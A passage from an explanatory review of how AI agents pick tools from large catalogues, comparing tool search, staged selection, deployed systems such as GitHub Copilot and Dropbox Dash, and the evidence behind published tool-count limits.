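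That gain can't be credited to the cut alone, because Zhu, Su and colleagues also changed the model's training to give less weight to answers it was unsure of. They calibrated the threshold behind their 80% guarantee on 239 queries, some taken directly from the question sets and others written by a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2. In use, the trained model writes its own queries, and if these differ systematically from the calibration queries, the guarantee no longer holds.

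## Letting the agent search for tools, or choose in stages

Most of the retrievers described so far search once, using the user's words, before the model starts work. With tool search, the model writes the queries itself and can search again as the task develops, so it also influences how many tools it sees.

### How tool search works

Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the current documentation for Claude models, describes these steps:

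1. The developer sends the definitions of up to 10,000 tools and marks the ones that should stay out of the prompt.
2. Claude starts with only the search tool and any tools the developer left unmarked, ideally the three to five it uses most.
3. When Claude needs another tool, it writes a query, which can be either ordinary words for BM25 or a text pattern to match. The search covers the names and descriptions of the tools and their arguments.
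4. The search returns up to five tools, unless Claude asks for a different number.
5. The full definitions of those tools enter the conversation. Claude can call one of them or search again, and the tools it has found remain available in later turns.

Leaving the right tool off a short list now does less harm, because another query may find it. But the model has to notice that the tool is missing. The chance that it has seen the right tool after two searches is:

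```
recall after two searches = r1 + (1 − r1) × s × r2
```

Here r1 is the chance that the first search finds the tool, s is the chance that the model searches again after a miss, and r2 is the chance that the second search finds what the first one missed. If r1 is 80% and r2 is 50%, recall rises to 85% when the model searches again after half of its misses, and to 89% when it does so after 90% of them.

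A failed search is easier to notice when Claude gets an empty list than when it gets the wrong tool. For example, a search for the triangular sail might return `calc_area_triangle`, which needs three sides, and leave out `calculate_triangle_area`. Because the search appears to have worked, the model may call the wrong function instead of trying another query. With the full list, it could have compared the two functions.

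### What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, from November 2025, gives an example with more than 50 MCP tools. Listing all of them took the prompt to about 77,000 tokens before any work began. With tool search it came to about 8,700, including the few tools that Claude had looked up. (Anthropic puts the saving at 85%, although these figures imply 89%.)

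In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74% and that of Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. A full list already includes every tool, so search can't have improved recall. If both conditions used the same tasks, the full list must have lowered the models' accuracy. Opus 4.5 gained fewer points, but search removed 42% of its errors, close to the 49% it removed for Opus 4.

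Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks or tools these tests used, so the results can't show at what length a list becomes harmful. Both models are also old now. The current documentation covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2 but gives no accuracy figures for them.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* (2026) reports a test on 250 tasks from the MCP Atlas benchmark with 36 MCP servers connected. Putting the servers behind tool search cut total token use by 47% and left accuracy the same. The saving is smaller than Anthropic's partly because OpenAI counted every token used during a task, while Anthropic counted only the prompt at the start.

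GPT-5.4 may have handled the full list better than the two Claude models did. But the companies used different tasks and kinds of search, so their results don't isolate the effect of the model.

Other developers have adopted tool search mainly to save space. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes one called Hermes that hides MCP and plugin tools behind a search when their definitions would fill more than 10% of the model's context window. Anthropic offers an automatic setting with the same threshold. If each definition takes 200 tokens, the threshold is 100 tools for a model with a 200,000-token window and 500 for one with a million-token window. The second model isn't necessarily five times better at choosing, so the threshold helps manage space but gives little indication of accuracy.

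### A keyword search over 10,000 tools

In *Your agent can't find the tool it needs*, the developer Ng tested the search step without a model. Ng rebuilt the BM25 version of Anthropic's search from its documentation and ran 1,100 ToolRet requests through it. Each catalogue contained the tools that ToolRet labels as correct for the request, plus randomly chosen others.

| Tools in the catalogue | Requests with a correct tool in the top five |
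|---|---|
| 5 | 100% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 57% |
| About 37,000 | 44% |

At 10,000 tools, the most that Anthropic allows, the top five results included a correct tool for 57% of requests. The requests stayed the same as the catalogue grew, so harder requests can't explain the decline. At the same catalogue size, embedding search found a correct tool for 68% of requests with a small encoder and 72% with a larger one.

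Adding similar tools lowered success rates more than enlarging the catalogue did. With 1,000 tools, replacing the random ones with the closest matches to the right tool cut BM25's success rate from 79% to 52% and the larger encoder's from 91% to 65%.

The 57% is a ceiling only for a single search with a fixed query, though Ng calls it one that no model can raise. Ng used ToolRet's requests as written, whereas Claude writes its own queries, can search again and can ask for more than five results. Ng objects that rewording a query tends to return the same similar tools, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't include second searches.

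The scoring is lenient for tasks that need several tools, because requests had 2.39 correct tools on average and finding any one of them counted as a success. It can also be too strict, since Ng acknowledges that some of the tools counted as wrong would have done the job. For example, ToolRet has three tools for fetching all climate change news, from three versions of the same API. This second problem is probably worst in the test with similar tools.

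Gustin (2025), in *We Threw 4,000 Tools at Anthropic's New Tool Search. Here's What Happened*, tested the real service on 25 simple tasks with 4,027 tools and concluded that it might not be ready for catalogues of that size. Gustin works at Arcade, which maintains thousands of tools for agents. A test with only 25 tasks can reveal serious problems but can't measure a failure rate precisely.

### Agents that describe the tool they need

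Searching for tools with the model's own queries can work much better than searching with the user's words. In *MCP-Zero* (Fei, Zheng and Feng, 2025), the model states which kind of server it needs and what the tool should do, such as reading a file. An embedding search then finds matching servers and ranks their tools. If the result doesn't suit the task, the model can rewrite its request.

Fei and colleagues tested the model's written requests on 48 tools from the API-Bank benchmark, which has no servers, so the search looked for tools directly. It returned only its top result. When the search used the user's words, that result was right 71.6% of the time for single questions and 65.1% in longer conversations. The table compares searches using the model's request with a prompt that listed all 48 tools.

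| Model | Single questions: all tools listed | Single questions: model's request | Conversations: all tools listed | Conversations: model's request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 69.2% | 95.2% | 60.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7% | 95.2% | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.2% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 94.6% |

Rewriting the request raised the search's accuracy by more than 20 points for every model. Ng's figures may therefore understate what an agent would find, although searching 48 tools is much easier than searching 10,000.

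Searching for tools instead of seeing all 48 improved Claude 3.5's results by 26 to 30 points but made little difference for the other two models, which already chose well from the full list. Similarly, in a test with up to 2,797 tools, searching helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not GPT-4.1, because it was already accurate with the full list.

Later systems try to fix the search. *SING* (2026) points out that many MCP descriptions are vague or incomplete, and that a complicated need is hard to express in one request. It searches a graph that links tasks, servers and tools, so that one search can return tools that work together. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) addresses Ng's point about rewording. When an agent repeats a query, the system leaves out the tools the agent already has and returns the next best ones. Similar tools can then keep the right one out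 of the results only until the agent has seen them all, but each search adds up to 50 tools to the list.

Dai and colleagues trained ToolSearcher to search in two phases, first within a single category, where the results were hard to tell apart, and then across the whole catalogue. They credited a search only if it found a needed tool for the first time, and credited the final selection only if the searches had found every needed tool.

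### How often agents find their tools

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) measured search and selection separately for agents that work with images. The agents had to find their tools among 511 with a simple keyword search. The three strongest models found 87% to 88% of the tools in the reference solutions and called 81% to 83%, so they lost more of the needed tools during the search than after it. A weaker model found only 70%. Strong models with similar search results still differed by about 15 points in how many tasks they completed.

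An awkward way of searching can be far worse than a long list. In their experiment with 128 functions, Patel and colleagues also had models look up function definitions in files. The 14 models averaged 81% accuracy with all 128 definitions in the prompt, but 22% when the definitions were in files. Even when the files held only the functions each request needed, average accuracy was 54%, so much of the problem must lie in the file method itself. Patel and colleagues included this method only for reference and don't consider it normal practice.

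### Choosing a group first

An agent can also narrow the list by choosing in stages. With 100 tools in ten groups of ten, it first picks a group and then a tool, so two choices among ten replace one among 100. Both have to be right:

```
accuracy in two stages = accuracy of the group choice × accuracy within the right group
```

If a model chooses a group and then a tool within it, and each choice is right 90% of the time, it picks the right tool 81% of the time. A model that picks correctly from the full list 85% of the time would do better without the groups. To match 95% accuracy on the full list, the model has to make each choice correctly about 97.5% of the time.

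Choosing in two stages looks much more accurate under the earlier formula for random rivals. The right tool has 99 rivals in the full list, but only 9 in each of the two smaller choices, or 18 in total. If it has a 99% chance of beating a random rival, the formula gives an accuracy of 37% with the full list and 83% with two stages.

In practice, tools are grouped by subject rather than at random, which makes the group easier to choose but leaves the most similar tools together in the second choice. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time with the full list, and all its mistakes are confusions within a group. Its second choice will still be right only 90% of the time, so if it picks the right group 98% of the time, its overall accuracy falls to about 88%. Staging helps when the mistakes come from confusion with tools in other groups or from the length of the prompt.

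*EvoDS* (2026), which describes a data science agent, proves that the upper limit on the error rate is lower when a manager model picks a specialized agent and that agent picks the tool. The proof counts rivals in much the same way as the calculation above. It also assumes that choosing the agent is no harder than the hardest comparison in the full list, which may be false if the agents' roles overlap. Lowering the upper limit doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

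Some evidence suggests that choosing a group of tools is easier than choosing a tool within it. *AgentFlux* (2025) found that a small model could pick the right set of tools, such as those for the file system, without extra training, but it used a specially trained version of the model to choose within each set. In the January 2026 experiment with synthetic skills, choosing a category first also helped, even though the second choice still included near-synonyms.

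OpenAI's tool search lets a model choose in stages. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, the model first sees only the name and description of each group of functions or MCP server, then loads the functions inside when it needs them. OpenAI recommends fewer than ten functions per group. Because the model can see what kinds of tools exist, it is less likely to overlook an entire kind than a model that has to search without this information. If developers don't group their functions, the model sees every function's name and description from the start, and tool search delays loading only the arguments.

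An agent that chooses the wrong group can't reach the right tool. *TaReD* (2026) arranges tools in a tree where, for example, shopping tools are divided into catalogue, cart and order tools. It adds links between related branches so that an agent can move to another branch if the current one doesn't have the tool it needs.

### A router for a small model

AgentWeave narrows the list before the model sees it, using rules. It can remove tools that the user isn't allowed to use, and it matches the rest against the needs it detects in the request. Singla and colleagues tested it on 48 BFCL tasks with a model of 1.5 billion parameters:

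| Method | Average tools shown | Tasks solved | All original functions kept | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 16 | 0 of 48 | 100% | 55.9 seconds |
| Eight random tools | 8 | 0 of 48 | 10% | 30.6 seconds |
| Eight from embedding search | 8 | 0 of 48 | 67% | 35.9 seconds |
| AgentWeave | 4.8 | 6 of 48 | 54% | 27.4 seconds |

The six extra successes are statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.03). Embedding search more often kept all the functions that came with the original task, so better recall can't explain them. AgentWeave's lists were shorter and may have contained fewer confusing tools. Singla and colleagues didn't test embedding search with five tools, which would have shown whether length alone made the difference.

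The zeros are a bigger problem, because the model failed all 32 tasks for which embedding search kept every original function, even with only eight tools to choose from. Something other than list length, such as the format of the calls, may have caused many of these failures. The experiment shows that a router can help a model that barely works, but it tells us little about how a router would affect a strong model.

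### Merging and rewriting tools

If similar tools cause most of the errors, removing the overlap may help more than searching through overlapping tools. Ng cites ToolScope, which merges tools with overlapping names and descriptions and improved selection accuracy by up to 38.6%. ToolScope also uses a better retriever, so not all of that gain comes from merging. Ng suggests that a cleanup could recover the 27-point gap between random and similar tools in the search step, but that is closer to an upper limit, since many similar tools do different jobs and can't be merged.

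Merging also changes the scoring. If two tools do the same thing and only one counts as correct, merging them turns some wrong answers into right ones without changing anything for the user. A fair test would accept either tool before the merge.

Rewriting definitions is an option when tools have to stay separate. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) proposes changing tool schemas to suit the model. It distinguishes inventing a plausible tool name that isn't on the list from picking the wrong listed tool, whether a similar one, such as `send_sms` instead of `send_email`, or an unrelated one. Familiar names should mostly help with the first error. If the model confuses two real tools, their descriptions need to explain more clearly how they differ.

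Longer tool definitions can justify the extra tokens, because cutting every definition to the minimum could remove information the model needs. In an internal Anthropic test, accuracy on complicated arguments rose from 72% to 90% when examples of correct calls were added to the definitions.

### Writing code instead of calling tools one by one

A model can also write a short program that calls several tools. Patel and colleagues tested 14 models on 309 BFCL requests and found that 11 did at least as well with code as with ordinary calls. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra each gained 10.6 points. Three older OpenAI models lost 20 to 27 points because they wrote line breaks incorrectly, which lowered the average for code to 77.0%, compared with 78.6% for ordinary calls.

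Calling tools through code helped most when a task needed many calls at once. In the ordinary format, Claude Sonnet 5 made all the required calls when there were up to 70, but failed completely at 100. Code still worked every time at 100. But the functions in these tests only returned their own arguments, so the results don't show how well the programs would handle real data.

Anthropic reports that letting the model call tools from code reduced average token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297, because intermediate results no longer passed through the prompt. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark.

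Letting the model write code shortens the candidate list only if the system also keeps the tool definitions out of the prompt. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, the prompt still described every available function, and the model still had to pick the right ones. According to *Harness Engineering*, the coding agent OpenCode has an experimental mode in which the model sees a single tool for running scripts, and the scripts use the MCP catalogue.

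## Reports from deployed systems and developers' rules of thumb

Companies that run agents can test a shorter tool list on real catalogues and real requests, including requests that few benchmark writers would think of, such as the bare resource IDs that some Alibaba users send. But they often change the search, the descriptions or the model at about the same time as they shorten the list, and they are more likely to publish changes that worked.

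One of the few published setbacks involves Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* describes how GitHub replaced the code reviewer's own tools for exploring code with three general ones that other Copilot products already used. Reviews got worse at first, even though the new set was no larger than the old one. GitHub published even this account only after it had found a way to improve the results.

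### What Microsoft counted

Tool-space interference occurs when tools that work well separately make an agent less effective together. The term comes from Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, which gives the example of a coding agent that can reach GitHub through a browser, the command line or an MCP server. The agent has to choose between them at every step, and if it switches branches in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch.

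To see how often the conditions for interference occur, the researchers launched MCP servers from two public registries and recorded what each one offered. After they removed duplicates and servers that were empty or wouldn't start, 1,470 remained:

- Most servers had four tools or fewer. The largest had 256, and the next ten had more than 100 each.
- Of roughly 12,600 tools, 775 had the same name as a tool on another server. The most common shared name was "search", which 32 servers used.
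- Half of the tools that the researchers managed to call returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but one returned more than 557,000.

These figures describe servers, and an agent's list of tools depends on which servers its user connects. GitHub's server had 91 tools and Playwright's, which controls a web browser, had 29, so an agent connected to both would have 120. Two tools called "search" clash only if the same agent has both. Some programs, including Claude Code, prevent this by adding a unique prefix to each name.

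The researchers didn't measure interference itself in the survey, because they never gave an agent the same tasks with and without extra tools. They cite a drop of up to 85% for some models as evidence that long lists do harm. That figure matches the top of the range reported by Kate and colleagues, whose percentages don't follow from their own accuracy figures. Easterbrook and Payne say in a later talk, *Tool-space Interference*, that extra tools reduce performance in practice, but they give no numbers.

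Microsoft's survey counted 775 name collisions but didn't check where any agent's calls went. *The Dependency Bomb in Your Tool Catalog* (2026), an article on the software engineering blog tianpan.co, draws a stronger conclusion from the survey, that the collisions silently send calls to the wrong tools. Experiments with similar tools make such errors plausible.

The survey also used GPT-4.1 to check 5,983 tool results that carried no error flag, and it judged that 3,536 of them described an error in their text. Some of these errors may have occurred because the researchers weren't logged in to the services they were testing. Errors like these could distort reports from deployed systems, because an agent can choose the right tool and fail because the tool doesn't work. A company that counts only completed tasks can't tell this apart from a wrong choice.

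### GitHub Copilot's 13 core tools

In the code editor VS Code, Copilot used to show the model about 40 built-in tools, plus any from the user's MCP servers. In *How we're making GitHub Copilot smarter with fewer tools*, GitHub describes cutting the 40 to 13, which cover reading and editing files, searching the code and using the terminal. GitHub put the other built-in tools into four groups, including one for notebooks and one for testing, and the model can open a group when it needs it.

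The changes raised success rates on programming benchmarks by 2 to 5 percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a live comparison, users with the shorter list received the first token 190 milliseconds sooner on average and the complete response 400 milliseconds sooner.

If GitHub used the same tasks for both tool lists, the full list must have lowered the success rate, as in Anthropic's tests of tool search. GitHub also reports that with all 40 tools, the agent ignored explicit instructions and made unnecessary calls.

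The size of the benefit is less certain. GitHub doesn't say how many times it ran the benchmarks, and a two-point gain could be noise. It chose the 13 tools partly from performance data, so if those data came from the same benchmarks, the measured gain is probably too high. The benchmarks test software engineering tasks that rarely need a notebook tool, so hiding such tools barely lowers the scores, but it might slow down a user who works in notebooks all day. GitHub reports only response times from the live comparison, not whether real users' tasks succeeded more often.

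GitHub also changed how Copilot handles tools from MCP servers. Copilot sorts these tools into groups by the similarity of their embeddings, and the model used to open one group after another until it found the right one. When asked to fix a bug and merge the result, it might open the search, documentation and local Git tools before it found the merge tool. Copilot now compares the request with every tool's embedding and puts the best matches in the list from the start.

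In GitHub's benchmarks, the right tool was already visible 94.5% of the time when the model needed it, compared with 87.5% when a language model selected the tools and 69.0% with a fixed default list. (GitHub reports a 27.5-point improvement over the default list, but the difference between its figures is 25.5.) These percentages are a form of recall, and a miss does less harm than in most retrieval systems because the model can still open the group that contains the tool.

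A later live test suggests that tool search saves much less in ordinary use than in demonstrations. VS Code's *Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports a four-day experiment in which tool search reduced the median number of tokens per turn by 10% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for GPT-5.5, and the median time to complete a turn by 5% for both. In OpenAI's test with 36 MCP servers, it saved 47% of tokens. The median Copilot user probably has far fewer servers connected, and much of the prompt in a coding session is likely to be code and conversation. VS Code doesn't report success rates for this experiment.

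### How Dropbox merged its search tools

Dropbox shortened its list by merging tools. Its assistant, Dash, answers questions about a company's files and messages, which may be spread across many apps. Each app had its own tools for searching and for finding items by name or ID. Lewis (2025) reports in *How Dash uses context engineering for smarter AI* that more tools often made Dash slower and less accurate. One request might need documentation from Confluence, meeting notes from Google Docs and a project's status from Jira, and the model didn't reliably call all the tools it needed.

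Dropbox replaced these tools with a single one that searches an index of all the connected apps. Clemm (2026), in *Engineering VP Josh Clemm on how we use knowledge graphs*, says the single tool replaced five to ten retrieval tools. Neither account gives accuracy before and after the change.

The only comparison with numbers is about speed. Clemm says a simple query can take up to 45 seconds for some agents that use MCP, while Dropbox's index returns content within seconds. But the first figure seems to cover an agent's whole answer and the second only a search. Dropbox also prepares the index's content in advance, whereas MCP servers have to query each app when the request arrives.

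Several other changes could have improved Dash's accuracy. The index can include company-wide content that a user's own connections may not reach, and it ranks results using links between people, documents and meetings. Dropbox also moved the writing of search queries to a separate agent and stopped putting full tool results in the prompt. Lewis noticed that accuracy fell during longer jobs and attributes this to the text that tool calls had added. A shorter list of tool definitions wouldn't remove that text.

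Dropbox's experience is better evidence for merging tools with overlapping jobs than for any particular list length. Merging three searches into one gave the model fewer searches to remember as well as fewer tools to choose from.

### A company test with up to 100 tools

In *Benchmarking Gemini's tool-calling limits (+ the cost of "cheaper" models)*, the software company Fullstory describes a test to find out how many tools its agents could handle. It gave two Gemini models every number of tools from 1 to 100, with five trials at each length.

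Gemini 3 Flash made almost no mistakes. When it had to make five calls in a strict order, it succeeded in 498 of 500 trials, failing once with 71 tools and once with 81. When one call was enough, the only reported drop in its success rate was at 63 tools, where it answered in text instead of calling a tool. Five trials at one list length are weak evidence, but it completed all 50 of the five-call trials with 91 to 100 tools. If those trials were independent, its true failure rate in that range was probably below 6%.

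The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did much worse. Fullstory reports that its scores on single calls varied between 40% and 100% once the list passed 13 tools. But there were only five trials per length, and a model with a constant success rate of 80% would score between 40% and 100% about 99% of the time. The variation may be mostly chance, so it doesn't establish 13 as a meaningful limit. The model's score of 0% on two-call tasks with 98 tools is less likely to be due to chance.

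Fullstory concludes that developers using Gemini 3 Flash don't need to filter lists of fewer than 100 tools. That is reasonable for tools and requests like the ones it tested, but Fullstory doesn't report how similar the tools were or how many different requests it used. Fifty successes on the same easy request would be weak evidence that the model can choose correctly from a list with several similar tools.

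### Where the official limits come from

The best-known limit comes from OpenAI's *Function calling*, which advises developers to make fewer than 20 functions available at the start of a turn but calls this "just a soft suggestion". It gives no data to support the number and tells developers to measure how their own system performs with different numbers of functions.

The number has also stayed the same across several generations of models. Microsoft Research quoted the same limit in 2025, when GPT-5 was new, and the guide's examples now use GPT-6 Astra. The main change is that the limit now applies to the functions available at the start of a turn, rather than all those available at any one time, since newer models can search for more.

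Some retellings of this advice leave out that the limit is only a suggestion. Easterbrook and Payne, for example, describe OpenAI as recommending "well below 20" tools, which is also stricter than the guide. They also mention that OpenAI's programming interface accepted at most 128 tools, but that is a technical limit, not evidence of how many tools a model can choose from accurately.

Anthropic sets its limit higher, warning in its current documentation that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool beyond 30 to 50 tools. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote on the same page that accuracy "degrades significantly" past that point. By November it had removed the word "significantly" but kept the range. Anthropic cites no test for this range and applies it to every model that supports tool search, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Claude Fable 5.2. Models that differ so much in ability are unlikely to all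 start struggling at the same number of tools.

Anthropic also recommends tool search for anyone with 10 or more tools, or with definitions that take up more than 10,000 tokens. Its published tests show that search helped two older models with large libraries, but they don't show that it helps with 10 tools. Anthropic notes that searching adds a step before the model can use each new tool, so the savings have to outweigh the delay.

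### A recommendation that its authors withdrew

*MCP Server Architecture Patterns for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Rodrigues and Vas, June 2026) seemed to supply the production data that these guidelines lack. Rodrigues and Vas reported how often models picked the right tool on ANSYR, a voice AI platform run by Rodrigues's company. They described the data as records from the first quarter of 2025, with people reviewing 200 conversation turns for each range of tool counts. Based on the results, they recommended a budget of 10 to 15 tools.

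In October they withdrew the analysis because they couldn't trace the numbers to any production records. Someone had written the numbers into the analysis script as constants instead of calculating them from data. Both models named in the analysis had also come out after the quarter in which the records were supposedly made, which a reader could have noticed by looking up the release dates.

Rodrigues and Vas also withdrew every recommendation that depended on the analysis. In the corrected paper, they still advise showing only the relevant tools when a merged catalogue grows large, but say they didn't measure how large is too large. The rest of the paper, which describes common ways to design MCP servers, didn't depend on the withdrawn numbers.

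This paper no longer supports a budget of 10 to 15 tools, though that budget may still be right. Citations of the June version for that range refer to a result that doesn't exist. The range also appears in tianpan.co's *The Tool Selection Problem*, which says that listing every tool works up to around 10 to 15 tools but cites no measurement.

### Tracing a fall from 43% to 2%

The same tianpan.co article credits the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard with finding that accuracy on calendar scheduling tasks fell from 43% to 2% when the number of tools rose from 4 to 51.

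The source is probably a different test, described in *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025) by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. In that test, GPT-4o ran an email assistant that schedules meetings, and its score on calendar tasks dropped to 2% when the assistant had seven areas of responsibility. The figures 43%, 4 tools and 51 tools don't appear in the text, so the match isn't certain. But 51 tools would be about seven for each area, the same number as in the assistant's customer support area.

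LangChain started with an assistant that handled only scheduling, then added other areas, such as human resources and legal compliance. It ran the same 30 calendar tasks three times at each size, so harder requests can't explain the decline. However, each new area added a page of instructions as well as tools, and LangChain didn't test the two separately.

The score also depended on more than selection accuracy. To pass, the assistant had to make exactly the expected calls in the expected order and then send an email that another model judged acceptable. The calendar tasks needed only two scheduling tools and one for email. Their main difficulty was following detailed rules about when to meet different people. LangChain found that assistants forgot such rules more often as the prompt grew, so the fall to 2% may have had little to do with choosing among 51 tools.

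GPT-4o's result was also unusually bad. OpenAI's o1 passed 71% of calendar runs with only the scheduling area, and its accuracy stayed about the same when LangChain added other areas. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% from the beginning because it never sent the email. Someone could cite o1's result from the same experiment to argue that extra tools do no harm.

The 43% is unrelated to the 43.13% from RAG-MCP, which tianpan.co (2026) cites in another article. The RAG-MCP figure is the score of a retriever that passed a single server to the model.

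### Which rules have measurements behind them

The table compares each rule with the evidence published for it and with the closest test of the same question.

| Rule | Evidence published with it | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn (OpenAI) | None | In Patel and colleagues' small test, 14 models averaged 2.3 points lower with 128 functions than with only the ones they needed |
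| Accuracy falls beyond 30 to 50 tools (Anthropic) | None | Laddha and colleagues' three small models lost 5 to 6 points between 10 and 50 tools and another 3 to 5 between 50 and 100 |
| Tool search from 10 tools (Anthropic) | Gains with large libraries | None near 10 tools |
| A budget of 10 to 15 tools (Rodrigues and Vas) | Withdrawn | None on the same platform |
| 13 core tools in Copilot (GitHub) | 2 to 5 points on benchmarks, and faster responses | None with other core sets |
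| 15 retrieved tools at Alibaba (Li and colleagues) | A comparison of eight lengths | The same comparison, which is good evidence against 5 tools but weak evidence against 50 |
| No filtering below 100 tools with Gemini 3 Flash (Fullstory) | Five trials at each length | Xu and colleagues found that some other recent models did no worse with 128 tools than with 8 |

The rules with the best evidence each apply to one system. GitHub's 13 tools suit a coding agent, and Alibaba's 15 depend on a search that almost always ranks the right tool in the top 15, so neither number is a good default for a different catalogue. The general limits from OpenAI and Anthropic are cautious starting points. The older small models did lose accuracy within those ranges, but their losses began before 50 tools and continued beyond 50, with no sign of a threshold.

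Anthropic's limit of 10,000 tokens is easier to justify than any limit on the number of tools, at least as a way to control cost, because it accounts for the length of the definitions. Fifty tools would reach it at 200 tokens each, but between 7 and 21 would reach it with definitions as long as those Li and colleagues measured for Alibaba's networking tools.

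## Tasks that need several tools, and the cost of a wrong call

Most of the measurements behind these rules come from requests that need one tool. When a task needs several, small differences in recall or accuracy between list lengths can become large. Assuming the chances are independent, if each of six tools has a 98% chance of being on the list, all six are on it about 89% of the time (0.98^6). If a model makes five picks and each has an 81.4% chance of being right, as with 15 tools at Alibaba, all five are right about 36% of the time.

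Repeating both calculations for three of the lengths in Alibaba's sweep gives:

| Tools listed | Recall for one tool | All of six tools listed | One pick right | All of five picks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86.4% | 42% | 75.7% | 25% |
| 15 | 98.2% | 90% | 81.4% | 36% |
| 50 | 98.8% | 93% | 80.0% | 33% |

Lengthening the list from 5 tools to 15 raises recall by 12 points when a task needs one tool, but by 48 points when it needs six. This assumes a separate search and list for each tool. If one list has to serve the whole task, a short one does even worse, because a list of five can't hold six tools.

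### Errors that cluster and errors that agents fix

Real agents depart from these figures because their errors aren't independent. Suppose a model picks the right tool 95% of the time on 80% of tasks and 27% of the time on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 81.4%, but it gets all five picks right on 62% of tasks, compared with 36% if its errors were independent.

Retrieval errors cluster in the same way. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, ran 7,961 ToolRet requests through several retrievers and grouped the results by the number of tools needed. The table compares the results of one embedding search with those expected from its recall if its misses were independent.

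| Tools needed | Average share found in the top ten | All found, if independent | All found, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.2% | 37% | 42.6% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 10% | 16.9% |
| 4 or more | 45.9% | 4% at most | 12.9% |

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. A model that fixed half of its wrong picks would raise its accuracy per pick from 81.4% to 90.7%, and its chance of making five correct picks in a row from 36% to 61%. Telling the model exactly what went wrong seems to matter. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed the tools' descriptions and argument names for 200 BFCL requests and added three distractors to each list. A program checked each call against the tool definitions and returned any errors to the model, which raised the accuracy of the small Qwen3.5-9B from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, simply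 asking again raised it by only two points.

Some mistakes cause others, though. An agent that looks up the wrong customer will pass the wrong ID to every later call.

### How often a search finds every tool

Zhang's main experiment measured completeness on two harder sets of requests. AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and its 345 requests each need between 2 and 12 of 456 APIs. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks over 257 tools from real MCP servers. Zhang compared BM25, embedding search and Fei and colleagues' MCP-Zero with four other designs:

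- In the splitting method, a language model divides the request into parts, and an embedding search runs for each part.
- Graph-of-Skills follows links between tools whose outputs and inputs fit together.
- With AnyTool, language models browse the apps and then the APIs inside them.
- COLT learns from example requests which tools belong together.

| Method | AppWorld, top 4 | Top 8 | Top 16 | MCP-Bench, top 4 | Top 8 | Top 16 |
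|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 12.6% |
| Better of two embedding searches | 0.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 16.5% | 25.2% | 33.0% |
| Splitting the request | 0% | 1.2% | 3.5% | 16.5% | 22.3% | 35.9% |
| MCP-Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 22.3% | 24.3% |
| Graph-of-Skills | 0% | 0% | 9.6% | 21.4% | 22.3% | 24.3% |
| AnyTool | 10.7% | 21.2% | 30.1% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 39.8% |
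| COLT | 11.0% | 22.0% | 32.8% | 25.2% | 33.0% | 58.3% |

At least half of the AppWorld requests need six or more tools, so a list of four can't include every tool they need. Even with 16 tools on the list, completeness is low, and COLT's is still rising steeply. Of the tools COLT missed, 58% on AppWorld and 90% on MCP-Bench ranked between 17th and 50th, so a list of 50 would have included them. By contrast, Alibaba's recall for single tools had nearly stopped rising by a list length of 15.

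The two best methods, COLT and AnyTool, need different resources. COLT makes no language model calls during a search, but it had to be trained on 75 to 90 labelled requests for the catalogue it searches. Training doesn't guarantee success, since a simplified version of HYSET, another trained method, completed no AppWorld requests. AnyTool needs no training but typically made 31 to 38 model calls per request, which took about five minutes and 90,000 to 100,000 tokens. Both full catalogues would fit in the prompt, at about 65,000 and 59,000 tokens. But an agent would have to read the full list at every step, and Zhang didn't test how well it would choose tools that way.

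To test whether completeness affects success, Zhang ran an agent on 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent could call only the APIs on its list, which was either the exact set the task needed or COLT's top 16.

| | Solved with exactly the needed APIs | Solved with COLT's top 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 16 complete (21 tasks) | 20 | 21 |
| Top 16 incomplete (39 tasks) | 26 | 2 |

The extra APIs in the complete lists did no visible harm, but missing ones nearly always caused failure. The agent solved two thirds of the same 39 tasks when it had every API, so the difficulty of the tasks can't explain this. It also used about twice as many prompt tokens with COLT's lists, largely because it took more steps, so a short list that lacks a tool can use more tokens than a longer one. An agent that could search again would probably solve some of the tasks that failed.

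Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) report much higher completeness for a deployed system in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*. Arcade, the company they work for, gives agents access to about 8,200 tools through three fixed ones. In their tests with Codex, the first recommendation covered every required tool in 93% of sessions. Agents completed as many tasks as they did with a fixed list of 100 tools, using 17% fewer input tokens with Codex and 40% fewer with Claude Code. Arcade's workflows and Zhang's requests differ too much to tell how much of the gap in completeness comes from the retriever.

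### Prerequisites at Alibaba

The tools a search misses are often prerequisites that another tool needs but the user doesn't mention. In 162 of AnyTool's 241 incomplete AppWorld lists, the main problem was that it had found an API but not the ones that produce its inputs.

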